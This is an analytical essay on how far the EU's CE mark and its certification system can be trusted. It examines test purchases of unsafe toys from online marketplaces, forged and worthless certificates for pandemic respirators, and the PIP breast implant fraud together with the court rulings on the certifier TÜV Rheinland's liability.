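Manufacturers have reasonable arguments against outside certification. They already test their products, so an outside laboratory largely repeats the work, charges for it and delays the launch. The delay hurts most in electronics, where a model may sell for only a year or two. Manufacturers also point out that under EU law they remain legally responsible for a product even after a notified body has approved it, so a serious company has the same reason to get it right whether it self-declares or seeks certification.

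The liability argument works well for a company with a name and assets to lose, but it is much weaker for a trader who would shut down after an accident. Three of the ten chargers that failed in Canada had no brand name.

Compulsory certification does not stop such traders either. All 56 Canadian chargers were supposed to have a genuine certification mark, but 35 did not. OSHA's laboratories have one advantage over both self-declaration and a one-off type examination, because they inspect the factory after certifying the product. They therefore have a chance to notice a change of component like the one that put too much phthalate in the Dutch toy.

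Whichever system a country chooses, honest firms pay for testing. Kemikalieinspektionen notes that a company that ignores the rules has lower costs and can charge less. Without effective inspection, a charger may therefore be the cheapest on the shelf because nobody tested it.

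## Toys sold through online marketplaces

When a parent buys a toy on an online marketplace such as Temu or AliExpress, there may be no shop to check it for the CE mark. The seller, often in China, posts the toy to the parent. The law treats the marketplace only as an intermediary, so it does not take on the shop's duty to check. This trade has grown fast. Ashton reports that 4.6 billion low-value parcels (worth up to €150) entered the EU in 2024, up from 1.4 billion in 2022, and informal figures put the 2025 total at 5.8 billion.

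### Seventy unbranded toys

For *The online toy safety gap* (2025), staff at Toy Industries of Europe, the trade association of European toy makers, searched seven marketplaces, including Amazon, Shein and Temu, in ten categories from baby rattles to slime. They chose toys from the first pages of results, taking only unbranded toys or unknown brands from sellers outside the EU. They bought the toys and sent them to a laboratory that was a notified body for toys.

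Of the 70 toys, three passed every test. The other 67 (96%) broke at least one rule. Of these, 60 (86% of all the toys) had a safety failure, and seven had only lesser faults, such as a missing address or CE mark. The most common danger was choking, since 26 toys contained small parts or shed them during testing. A child could reach the batteries in seven toys. Some toys released magnets strong enough to clamp together inside the gut, and some slime contained too much boron, which is toxic to the reproductive system.

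None of these hazards is new to toy makers. Rules on small parts in toys for young children go back to the 1970s, and the association says that basic laboratory testing would have caught every fault. Many of the toys failed because of their design, so testing a single sample would have been enough to find the fault. Many can never have had a true declaration, unlike the Dutch toy with too much phthalate, whose declaration was true at first and later became false.

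The association's members compete with the sellers and want the EU to regulate the marketplaces, so they gain from a high figure. That interest matters most for the choice of toys. The association left out known brands, and it warns that the results do not represent all toys on the platforms. It also bought 13 toys because it already suspected they were unsafe. Ten looked identical to toys that had failed its 2024 test, and three matched a toy giraffe in the Safety Gate alerts. All 13 failed. Without them, 47 of 57 toys, or 82%, would have had a safety failure, so including them barely affects the result. Leaving out known brands probably matters much more.

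The repeat failures are also alarming because the ten toys from 2024 were still on the same platforms a year later, in some cases from the same seller. The giraffe's suction cups came off and could choke a child, and the marketplace removed the listing after the alert at the end of 2024. In 2025 the association's staff easily found what looked like the same giraffe and bought it on three platforms, from apparently different sellers and manufacturers. The suction cups came off all three.

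### The paperwork behind the mark

A manufacturer's documents are supposed to make it possible to check the CE mark. Some sellers had posted their documents on the product page, and the association looked at a few of them after the toys had failed.

A light-up "trick thumb" came with three certificates, two of which were identical. The test reports seemed to cover a different product from a different factory, and the toy in the photograph looked nothing like the one on sale. The reports also cited EN 71, the general toy standards, but the thumb failed EN 62115, the standard for electric toys, because its batteries were easy to reach.

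A toy fish had a declaration of conformity dated 5 November 2020 that cited a 2021 version of a standard. The declaration covered more than 50 item numbers, gave an address without a street, and named a different factory from the one on the product page. It omitted EN 62115, a standard the fish later failed. A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong without examining the fish. The association did not investigate whether anyone had forged these documents, as some mask suppliers forged theirs during the pandemic.

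Products from outside the EU must also have an "EU responsible person", someone inside the EU who verifies that the technical file and declaration exist and warns the authorities about risks. Five of the 70 listings did not name one. Twenty toys lacked the responsible person's name or address on the product or packaging, and in 11 cases the name online differed from the one that came with the toy. Some addresses appeared to be private homes.

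Eight of these responsible persons were named on 38 of the toys, and all 38 had safety failures. Of the other 32 toys, ten had no safety failures. Parents would benefit from knowing that a name recurs on unsafe toys, but they cannot see this from a single listing. The marketplace could see it, but the law does not require it to check that the address is right or that the person has agreed to the role.

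Official checks of listings can also miss false information. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a sweep of nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, in which authorities looked for details such as a responsible person and contact information. They found that 42% lacked at least one of these details, but a listing that gave an invented name for the responsible person could be among the other 58%.

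Customer reviews sometimes gave a better warning than the documents. The association went back to the reviews of toys that had failed and found buyers complaining of apparently the same faults, such as poor electrical insulation on a board of switches. Shoppers who trust reviews more than safety marks may therefore be right to do so, at least for dangers that a parent can see, unlike boron in slime. But the association read only the reviews of toys it knew were bad, so we don't know how often safe toys attract similar complaints.

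### Tests by others

The British Toy & Hobby Association, which represents toy makers in Britain, has run similar tests every year since 2018. In the latest round, 81% of the toys failed on safety and another 9% failed only on labelling, according to Spielwarenmesse's *2025 toy safety online marketplace investigation* (2025). That is close to the European result, but the British association has the same interest and also campaigns for rules on marketplaces.

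Unlike the toy makers, the consumer group Which? does not sell toys. Its *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces 'illegal' to sell* (2024) reports serious safety problems in 12 of the 23 toys Which? bought on six marketplaces. That share, 52%, is well below the toy makers' figures, but Which? tested against only parts of the standards and may have missed some dangers.

Which? also recorded whether each toy had a CE or UKCA mark. Six toys had neither, and all 12 toys that failed the safety tests had one or the other. Taken at face value, these counts mean that 12 of the 17 marked toys were dangerous and none of the six unmarked ones were. The mark appeared on 5 of the 11 toys without a serious problem (45%) and on all 12 dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A ratio below 1 means that finding the mark should have made a buyer more worried.

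Twenty-three toys are too few to justify shopping by that rule. But the result is a reason for caution about the standard advice to avoid unmarked goods, which worked well for the Swedish electrical products. A parent who followed that advice here would have rejected six of the safer toys and chosen from a group in which most were dangerous.

Public authorities have found high failure rates too. From April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance officers checked toys and small electronic devices from four big marketplaces. Ashton reports that 55% broke the rules and that a laboratory found 84% dangerous. A dangerous product also breaks the rules, so both figures can be right only if the laboratory tested a smaller group of more suspicious products.

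The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) covers 88 toys, such as remote-controlled cars and walkie-talkies, that 13 countries collected. In laboratory tests, 53 failed to meet the interference limits, and the number of failures rose to 71 after officials checked labels and instructions. A toy that exceeds the limits can disrupt radio services used for navigation and safety, though it probably won't hurt the child holding it. The toys were not especially cheap, at €40 on average, and a third came from physical shops. The Commission advised parents to avoid toys without a CE mark, but its announcement does not give the failure rate of toys that had one.

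In Austria, the government agency BAVG and the customs office had an accredited laboratory test 89 activity toys imported from outside the EU, mainly climbing frames and swings. Only 15 passed. Many of the others were unstable or could trap a child's head, neck or fingers. Five of the 62 toys bought online passed (8%), compared with 10 of the 27 from physical shops (37%).

Two thirds of the toys that passed came from a shop, compared with 17 of the 74 that failed. Buying from a shop therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, much better than the 1.2 for the CE mark on the Swedish electrical goods. It was still a poor guarantee, because most of the shop toys failed. Online selling does not seem to be the whole problem, since online sellers and shops sold almost equal numbers of harmful items in the British regulator's study of popular products, which included dolls. The big gap may exist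 only among less established sellers and products.

BAVG ended its announcement by urging consumers to buy only products with the CE mark, because it "guarantees compliance" with EU safety standards. The quotation comes from a machine translation, and the German may be a little softer. This is strange advice for parents, since 74 of 89 toys had failed and the law requires the mark on every toy.

### What the alert figures count

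Toys accounted for 16% of the 4,671 Safety Gate alerts in 2025, or roughly 750, second only to cosmetics. According to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026), the total number of alerts was the highest since the system began in 2003, and national authorities took 5,794 follow-up actions, 35% more than the year before.

An alert means that an official examined a product, judged it dangerous and told other countries. The number of alerts therefore depends on how often officials check products and how readily they report them, as well as on how much danger there is. The Commission attributes the record number partly to better sharing of information under newer rules. Toy Industries of Europe's *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026) points out that inspectors also check toys more often than most goods. The association has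 an obvious interest in saying so, but more checks do produce more alerts. Almost eight in ten cosmetics alerts were about a single banned fragrance, so one well-known target can dominate a category.

Safety Gate alerts also cannot show what share of toys are dangerous, because the system does not record how many toys people bought. One alert may concern a handful of units or a whole shipload, and the alert for the giraffe counted once, however many sellers went on offering it. Test purchases are a better guide to that share, even though each one covers a narrow and suspicious-looking part of the market.

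The alerts do work as a blacklist. In 2025, a Commission web crawler scanned more than 1.6 million websites for products already in Safety Gate and found over 20,800 of them.

### The new toy regulation and its passport

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the toy directive of 2009. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, when a few provisions, including some on the digital product passport, began to apply. Most of it applies from 1 August 2030, and until then companies can keep selling toys that meet the old directive, according to Eurofins' *EU Adopts New Regulation to Strengthen Toy Safety Across Europe*.

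Part of the regulation tightens the safety requirements by banning more hazardous chemicals, including ten bisphenols and substances that disrupt hormones. That should raise the minimum level of safety among companies that follow the law, but it will do little about the giraffe, which already broke the existing rules.

The passport targets false claims more directly. Before selling a toy, the manufacturer must create this record of how the toy complies, and must then keep it up to date. The record can be opened from the code on the toy. According to the Council of the European Union's *Toy safety*, importers will have to submit a passport at the border for every toy, including toys sold online, and border officials will scan it with a new IT system. The Commission will set the technical requirements in further legislation.

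Marketplaces will also have to design their pages so that sellers can show the CE mark, the warnings and a link to the passport. A toy that does not comply with the regulation will count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

### Making a false mark harder to use

Showing the CE mark on the product page will not stop anyone from using it falsely, and it gives dishonest sellers another place to put it. Shoppers could also think the mark means that the marketplace has checked the toy. In the British experiment, many of the people who remembered the "verified seller" badge understood it that way.

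Treating bad toys as illegal content helps only after somebody has found one. Authorities sweeping listings in 2025 found six cases in which a product had reappeared after a very large platform removed it. A seller can change the name on a listing much faster than an inspector can buy the toy and test it.

The passport is more promising because a computer could read the one for every toy that arrives. The manufacturer writes it, as it does today's declaration, so a company that would lie in one can lie in the other. But the computer could flag a passport that cites a standard from the following year, or names a responsible person already listed on several recalled toys. This would catch careless liars, and the fish's declaration suggests that there are plenty of those. A careful liar could still write a consistent passport for a toy that falls apart, or copy the code from a toy with an honest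 passport. Much depends on whether customs systems will check that a passport makes sense or only that it exists.

The European Product Act, which the Commission was drafting in September 2026, would go further. It would include marketplace liability and an import fee, whereas the EU's customs reform lets marketplaces choose whether to take on an importer's obligations. The Act is also meant to extend the passport to other products, according to a Commission reply published by the European Parliament (2026). *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) reported that the draft would also give customs new digital tools and that the proposal was due on 6 October 2026.

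Liability looks like the strongest of these measures against a false mark. Amazon and Temu cannot disappear after an accident as a small trader can, so if they were liable for dangerous toys, they would have a reason to test some toys before listing them. Toy makers and the consumer organisation BEUC both want the EU to make marketplaces more accountable.

The law should require platforms to verify that the company named as responsible for a toy is real and has checked the toy. In Toy Industries of Europe's *180 Toy Companies Call for Action on E-commerce Accountability*, manufacturers ask that every toy have an identifiable company in the EU responsible for its compliance, and that the platform take responsibility where there is none. But 65 of the 70 listings in the association's own test already named an EU responsible person. If a name were enough, platforms would have been responsible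 for only five toys, and the eight names that appeared on more than one listing would have met the requirement for 38 dangerous toys.

Marketplaces object that they cannot inspect everything. AliExpress told Which? that it asks sellers for documents and, where necessary, test reports. It said it also inspects some products, but that the volume of parcels makes it hard to check them all. A liable marketplace might just demand more certificates like the trick thumb's, but it would at least have a reason to read them. It could also buy samples, as the toy makers did with 70 toys.

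The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, concluded in April 2026 that the problems with market surveillance come from enforcement, not from the rules. More inspectors would help, and the import fee could pay for some. But even ten times as many customs checks in 2024 would have missed more than 999 in every 1,000 imports.

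## Forged and worthless certificates for pandemic masks

In the EU, most toys and kettles can go on sale once the maker declares that they meet the rules, but a notified body must first examine respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes. When hospitals ran short of masks in the spring of 2020, some sellers forged certificates of that examination, and others bought documents that only looked like certificates.

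### What a respirator needed

An FFP2 respirator has to stop at least 94% of the particles in a standard test, and an FFP3 at least 99%. The EU puts both in category III, its highest risk class for personal protective equipment (PPE). Category III products need an EU type examination certificate and outside checks on production, which are either random tests of masks or audits of the factory's system. The four-digit number beside the letters CE identifies the notified body that checks production, which may be different from the one that examined the design. Surgical masks are medical devices and follow different rules.

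In March 2020 the Commission relaxed the conformity assessment procedure for the emergency. The European Safety Federation, a trade association of equipment suppliers, reported on its warning page *suspicious certificates for PPE* (2020) that authorities could buy masks for health workers before the maker had completed the procedure, provided that the masks still gave the protection claimed. A mask with incomplete papers might therefore be legal, which probably made fraud harder to spot.

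### Four ways to fake an approval

The crudest method was to forge a certificate from a body that could approve masks. BSI, the British certifier behind the Kitemark, said in *Warning: fake Personal Protective Equipment (PPE) certificates* that some manufacturers were using false certificates to sell medical face masks. The European Safety Federation had seen an altered BSI type examination certificate. VUBP in the Czech Republic, Apave in France and Centexbel in Belgium also confirmed that certificates in their names were fake.

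Some forged certificates named bodies that had no authority to certify masks. *Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020), an investigation by the reporting network OCCRP and 16 European media partners, describes 30,000 "Love Surprise" masks that the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda bought for doctors and public employees. The masks, made by a Chinese company founded on 26 February 2020, came with a forged certificate in the name of ICR Polska. This Polish notified body was authorised to certify machinery and radio equipment but not masks, so even a genuine certificate from it would have been worthless.

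Another kind of deception used real documents from a body without the authority to approve the product. ICR Polska issued such documents for masks and other protective equipment. Each stated that the product met European standards, then added lower down, in smaller print, that the document did not confer a valid CE mark. OCCRP verified at least eight, for goods on sale in countries including Britain, Austria and Finland. In late March ICR Polska stopped issuing them and withdrew all those dated 1 to 26 March.

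The Federation also lists 22 Chinese institutes whose names appeared on such papers. Chinese laboratories can test masks, usually to Chinese standards, but they cannot issue an EU type examination certificate. Some of the papers classified FFP2 masks as category I, which requires only the maker's own declaration.

The largest trade the reporters found was in voluntary certificates, which sellers passed off as legally required ones. Most came from Ente Certificazione Macchine (ECM), a long-established certifier in Bologna and a notified body for radio equipment and some medical devices. When a manufacturer asked, ECM reviewed its documents and issued a "certificate of compliance" that had no legal force. The reporters verified at least 66 ECM certificates for protective equipment from the first half of 2020. Sellers sent such certificates to Swedish regions and towns in files labelled "CE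 certificates".

ECM's chief executive, Andrea Secchi, told the reporters that its Chinese customers knew they still needed a notified body, and that ECM was not responsible for misuse of its documents. The customers may have known this, but the hospitals reading the documents did not share that understanding. In early April Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, censured ECM for documents designed to "artfully instil" the idea that they complied with European law. Nearly three weeks later ECM offered a customer a "secondary verification of CE conformity" for Chinese masks, a procedure that does not exist in EU law, for €20,000 in advance. Vanhoutte said that authorised bodies charged about as much for a real assessment, including tests. Because the prices were similar, some manufacturers probably believed they were buying a real assessment.

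The last method was to print a real certification body's number on the mask without its permission. In March 2020 Lithuania's Central Prison Hospital received 3,000 FFP2 masks from a Chinese company, Kangyuan Jiankang Technology, which had an ECM certificate. Photographs show that the company's masks carried the CE mark and ECM's number, 1282, as if ECM had checked production. ECM called the use of its number on masks a fraud. The BBC's *Covid: One million masks for NHS fail high-grade safety tests* describes a BSI report on masks that the health service in England had distributed as FFP3. According to the report, the masks bore a discontinued number beside a "false" CE mark.

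### What the laboratories found

Between 31 March and 15 June 2020, Swiss laboratories assessed 151 respirators. They first checked certificates and product information against international databases, which weeded out suspect masks and cut the number they had to test by up to 35%. Of the masks they did test, 52% still failed at one laboratory and 60% at another.

Hospitals in the Netherlands did slightly worse. TU Delft, a technical university, reports in *Delft researchers unmask millions of unsafe face masks* that only a third of 140 million imported masks in 19 hospitals passed its researchers' test. The researchers presumably tested samples and counted each delivery as passing or failing as a whole. In Sweden, more than half of the masks with fake or questionable papers failed on filtration and overall quality, according to OCCRP, which gives no sample size.

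*Assessing the filtration efficiency and regulatory status of N95s and nontraditional filtering face-piece respirators*, a study of masks in American medical centres, found that some removed as little as 8% of fine particles, while an American N95 mask must remove 95%. At least one added particles to the air. Many of the poor masks carried claims to meet several national standards at once, which the researchers took as a sign of counterfeiting.

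The masks in these tests came mostly from new and untried suppliers, so the results do not give a failure rate for all respirators in Europe.

Bad papers did not always mean a bad mask, either. Vanhoutte thought that some manufacturers had bought needless documents for products that would have passed a proper examination. In the American study, some KN95 masks (the Chinese equivalent of the N95) passed a preliminary test despite having few or no identifying marks. Official alerts mix problems with papers and problems with masks. Cristal Standards' *Safety Gate (Previously called RAPEX) 2020 PPE Recalls* counts 164 European alerts about protective equipment in 2020. The most common complaint, in 76 of them, was that the right notified body had not certified the product, which is non-compliance but does not show whether the mask filtered.

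### Buyers in a hurry

The prison hospital's director, Ramunas Silobritas, had asked for FFP2 or FFP3 masks, and the boxes and documents matched. He had "no doubts" until a reporter told him that the masks were the subject of a Europe-wide alert. The local supplier, Delamode Baltics, had won dozens of contracts with Lithuanian hospitals, municipalities and the army, and public institutions bought this manufacturer's masks under at least 19 of them. OCCRP found misleading papers behind sales in at least 19 European countries. The European Commission also supplied medical masks to 17 member states and the UK, and someone who wanted to see the documents on their quality later complained to the European Ombudsman.

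Few of these buyers had experience with respirators, which had mostly been sold to construction and heavy industry. The buyers' usual suppliers had run out. The British Safety Industry Federation, in *bogus and suspicious certificates for PPE for COVID 19*, describes importers it had never heard of offering masks to a "desperate" market. Warnings also came late. The prison hospital's masks arrived in March, and at the start of April the European Safety Federation's list had only eight names. By the end of April it had about fifty, including honest bodies whose names forgers had used.

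When a Swedish hospital requested proper documents, the seller personally vowed that the masks met every FFP2 requirement and added a smiling emoji. Delamode's director told the reporters that ECM's certificates were "pre-certificates", neither valid nor invalid, and that a real one took much longer to get.

Buying doubtful masks can be reasonable when the alternative is none. But the hospital needs to know that they are doubtful, because a nurse who trusts an FFP2 label may stay longer beside a patient. Checking was still possible in a hurry. The Lithuanian army cancelled its contract after finding that Delamode had replaced the masks it promised with ones from Kangyuan Jiankang.

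### The "China Export" mark

Many people believe they can spot a false CE mark by its spacing, because China supposedly has its own "China Export" mark with the same two letters set closer together. A Czech member of the European Parliament described that mark as "visually identical" apart from the gap and asked the Commission what it would do about it (Roithová, 2007, *China Export (CE) mark feeding off the reputation of the European Conformité*).

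The Commission replied in January 2008 that it knew of no "China Export" mark. It said the story arose because some producers had drawn the ordinary CE mark in the wrong proportions. CE Marking Association's *CE marking and the Chinese Export logo*, advice from a British consultancy, takes the same view. No evidence of a separate mark has turned up since, but Martín Frías (2024), in *The CE marking and China Export marking*, told the Commission that China had created the logo in 2006. The earliest known mention of the mark is from 2004, on a Finnish fishing forum, and may have been a joke.

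Chinese manufacturers can lawfully use the CE mark if their products comply. Some honest manufacturers print the mark incorrectly, so the spacing between its letters is a poor test of whether a mask complies.

### What the registers could show

Buyers could have used better tests. UKAS's *Checking the Validity of CE Marked PPE*, guidance from Britain's accreditation body, lists what a genuine certificate must contain, including the notified body's name and number, the manufacturer's address, the type of mask and the expiry date. A respirator's certificate must also state that it is valid only in combination with checks on production. The buyer can then look up the notified body in NANDO, the Commission's public register, to see whether it is authorised to certify respirators. Anyone who looked up 1282 would have found a real notified body with no authority to certify masks.

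NANDO lists notified bodies but not the certificates they have issued, so a forged BSI certificate would pass this check. To catch it, the buyer has to check with the certifier. BSI puts a verification link in its PDF certificates, has a searchable directory, and will examine a doubtful certificate sent by email.

Several institutes on the Federation's list let buyers check certificates online, but a "valid" result meant only that the institute had issued the certificate, not that it had any legal force. ICR Polska's system also did not distinguish "invalid" certificates from "fake" ones.

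| Deception | Looking up the body in NANDO | Asking the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate from a body that can approve masks | Finds nothing wrong | Exposes it |
| Real document from a body with no authority over masks | Exposes it | May come back "valid" |
| Voluntary certificate passed off as the required one | Exposes it if the body has no authority over masks | May come back "valid" |
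| Real body's number printed without permission | Exposes it if the body has no authority over masks | Exposes it |

A careful buyer had to make both checks and know why one was not enough. To anyone else, the documents looked much the same. They had a logo, the name of the mask and often the letters CE, and the difference might be in the title or the small print. A hospital could not look up a mask's model number to see which body had approved it.

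The authorities' response was slow. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, opened an inquiry in March 2020 and by mid-May had identified more than 340 companies trading in counterfeit or substandard goods, according to eucrim's *OLAF Investigation into Fake COVID-19 Related Products*. Euronews (2021) reported over 1,000 suspicious businesses for the whole year. OLAF found almost 2.5 million fraudulent masks in 2020, according to Ara's *Two and a half million fraudulent face masks in the EU*, far fewer than the 140 million in the Delft figures.

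The European Commission stated the law most clearly in *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation* (2022), more than two years after the first shipments. A voluntary certificate must not bear the CE mark, and a notified body must not use its number for products outside its authority. National authorities should consider withdrawing the notification of a body that misuses it. By then authorities had noticed voluntary certificates for civil explosives and for machines used in explosive environments. The forgeries have continued, and in June 2026 Normec, a certification group whose website carries ECM's notices, posted an updated list of fake documents in ECM's name.

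CAICT's *European Union*, a note from a Chinese research institute, reports that in April 2024 the European Commission began studying the idea of a single database of conformity certificates for all CE-marked products. Customs officers and market surveillance authorities could check certificates against it. If notified bodies entered the certificates themselves, a forged one would have no matching record, and a body with no authority over masks could not add a mask certificate.

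## The PIP breast implants: a genuine certificate on a fraudulent product

A hospital that applied both checks from the mask shortage to a breast implant made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), in the south of France, would have found nothing wrong. The notified body existed, had authority over breast implants and would have confirmed that it had issued the certificate. But PIP was filling many of its implants with a gel that the certificate did not cover.

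### What TÜV Rheinland approved

PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the European Commission moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, so PIP also needed approval for the design. PIP submitted the design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

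The design file specified a medical silicone gel from the American company NuSil as the filling. The quality-system approval covered PIP's procedures for making implants that matched the file. The law did not require anyone to routinely open implants and analyse the gel.

A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using an unapproved industrial gel since October 2002, the month TÜV first renewed its approval. The fraud had been going on for about 16 months when PIP submitted the file that named NuSil's gel. TÜV's certificate was accurate about the design, but much of what PIP was selling did not match that design.

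TÜV inspected the factory 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard an audit was coming, and the company deleted its purchases of that gel from its database. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), a staff review, the fraud lasted so long because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance. The law had allowed them to make surprise visits, but they never had.

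### How the fraud came out

PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. Doctors seem to have reported only a limited number of these ruptures, but enough for AFSSAPS, the French regulator of medicines and medical devices, to see a trend. Its inspectors visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the design file. AFSSAPS recalled the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day.

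Up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, according to the Commission, including about 40,000 in Britain, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain. Many of the other implants went to Latin America, especially Brazil and Venezuela.

It is less clear how much physical harm the gel did. The French health ministry recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel was an irritant. Some other countries recommended only close monitoring. The EU's scientific committee on health risks concluded in 2012 that there was too little evidence to say whether PIP implants were more dangerous than other makers'. In 2014 it found no convincing medical or toxicological reason to remove an intact one. By then many women had already had the operation. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that more than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants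 eventually had them removed. Of those, 7,500 had suffered a problem such as a leak, an infection or inflammation, so thousands had surgery without any recorded problem.

Only part of PIP's production contained the industrial gel, so many women could not know whether they had it. Implants with the industrial gel bore the same CE mark as those with the approved gel, so the mark's likelihood ratio among PIP's implants was 1.

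### What a certifier owes the patient

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP alone, and that certification served to get devices onto the market, not to protect patients. It reasoned that letting patients rely on the contract would extend a certifier's liability indefinitely. It also found no fault on TÜV's part, because regular announced visits were enough if nothing looked suspicious.

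Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the directive on medical devices required. The EU court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*.

The judges first considered which inspections the directive required. It obliged a notified body to visit the factory when it audited the quality system, and to inspect periodically after that. It also said the body "may" make surprise visits and carry out tests during them. Several parties argued that these measures were optional and that notified bodies should have broad freedom to decide when to use them.

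The court agreed only in part. It concluded that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but does have a "duty to be alert". Once there is evidence that a device might not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. One of these is to suspend or withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, an obligation that would be a "dead letter" if the body could do nothing about such evidence.

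The court then considered whether patients could sue. It held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, which contradicted the German appeal court. But a law meant to protect people does not automatically give them a right to compensation. The directive had no provision on claims by patients, and although it required notified bodies to have liability insurance, the judges did not think this was enough to create such a right. They left the conditions for liability to national law, provided that it did not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible. Ireland, worried about unlimited liability, had asked the court to limit the judgment's effect in time, but the court saw no need.

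This rule is weak because how much evidence a certifier has depends on how hard it looks. A certifier that never opens the purchase records will find nothing suspicious in them, so a careless certifier could be better protected than a thorough one. The duty of diligence limits this problem, but the judgment does not specify how much a certifier must read before it can say that it saw nothing wrong.

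In Schmitt's case, according to the facts that the German courts sent to Luxembourg, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected its business records. The German appeal court still found no fault, because nothing had made TÜV suspicious.

### The French cases

French courts gave conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability over ten years. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable, and TÜV had to pay €5.8 million to about 1,700 women as an advance on their compensation. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision, finding that TÜV had met its obligations. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women technically had to repay the money, although TÜV had not decided whether to ask for it. The Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 ruling in October 2018. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the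 lower house of the French parliament, the Cour de cassation faulted the appeal court for not properly considering PIP's accounts.

In 2021 the appeal courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. Versailles ruled in TÜV's favour in January. In February a new ruling by the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first by an appeal court to uphold TÜV's liability. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that more than 13,000 women were due compensation, with an initial €3,000 each. In May the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for implants that stayed on the market after 1 September 2006, and it rejected many of the claims.

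On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It also quashed a Versailles ruling that had rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden. But it sent part of the dispute to the appeal court in Lyon, because the period of liability was still in doubt. The Aix court had started that period in April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had started it in September 2006, although it had found earlier warning signs. The Cour de cassation's corrections of these two dates suggest a starting point near TÜV's November 2004 audit, but it did not set a date.

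The dates matter because several hundred women had lost their claims under the Paris court's limit. It is unclear whether the Lyon court has since ruled on the cases it received.

Other courts have awarded larger sums. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, with payments ranging from €7,000 to more than €37,000, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal* (2024) reports that in January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British. That is an average of at least €16,500 each, close to the earlier figure. The other plaintiffs received nothing, and TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

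The Cour de cassation ruled on the certifier's liability again on 31 January and 5 June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court holds that a certifier can be liable if inspections it should have made could have revealed the defect. The guide's next edition, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), still cites both rulings.

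### The gel that PIP did not buy

TÜV Rheinland has consistently said that it did what the law required and that PIP deceived it too. After the 2018 ruling it said that the fraud "was undetectable", according to Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). A criminal court gave some support to the claim that PIP deceived TÜV when it convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of swindling the certifier as well as of aggravated fraud. He received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019.

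PIP deceived TÜV, but it left evidence of the fraud in its records. It deleted its purchases of industrial gel without inventing purchases of the approved gel, made by NuSil, to replace them. The records therefore showed purchases of NuSil's gel falling sharply from 2002 and stopping in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it.

TÜV argued that the shortfall was hard to spot. Its auditors worked by sampling, as professional auditing standards provide, so they reviewed some documents, questioned some staff and followed selected batches. They would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from those for many materials, including seven other NuSil gels, then work out how much gel the implants needed, allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said that *Schmitt* required such a check only if there were already signs of trouble with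 the filling.

I think this is TÜV's best argument. An auditor who samples a few orders checks them for problems and can easily overlook a missing order. If PIP was still buying other NuSil gels in 2004, the records would also have contained the right supplier's name.

The courts were not persuaded, mainly because TÜV's own auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The auditors had also reviewed PIP's purchasing department in the audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The evidence was therefore in records that TÜV had already examined, and the French judges treated it as a warning sign under *Schmitt*. In the German case, TÜV had never looked at business records, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome. The Aix court added that TÜV could have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

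TÜV also disputed that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, since such visits are not police searches. But PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors, so the French judges had good reason to think an unannounced inspector would have found the drums. An inspection in November 2004 could have ended the fraud more than five years earlier, before Schmitt received her implants.

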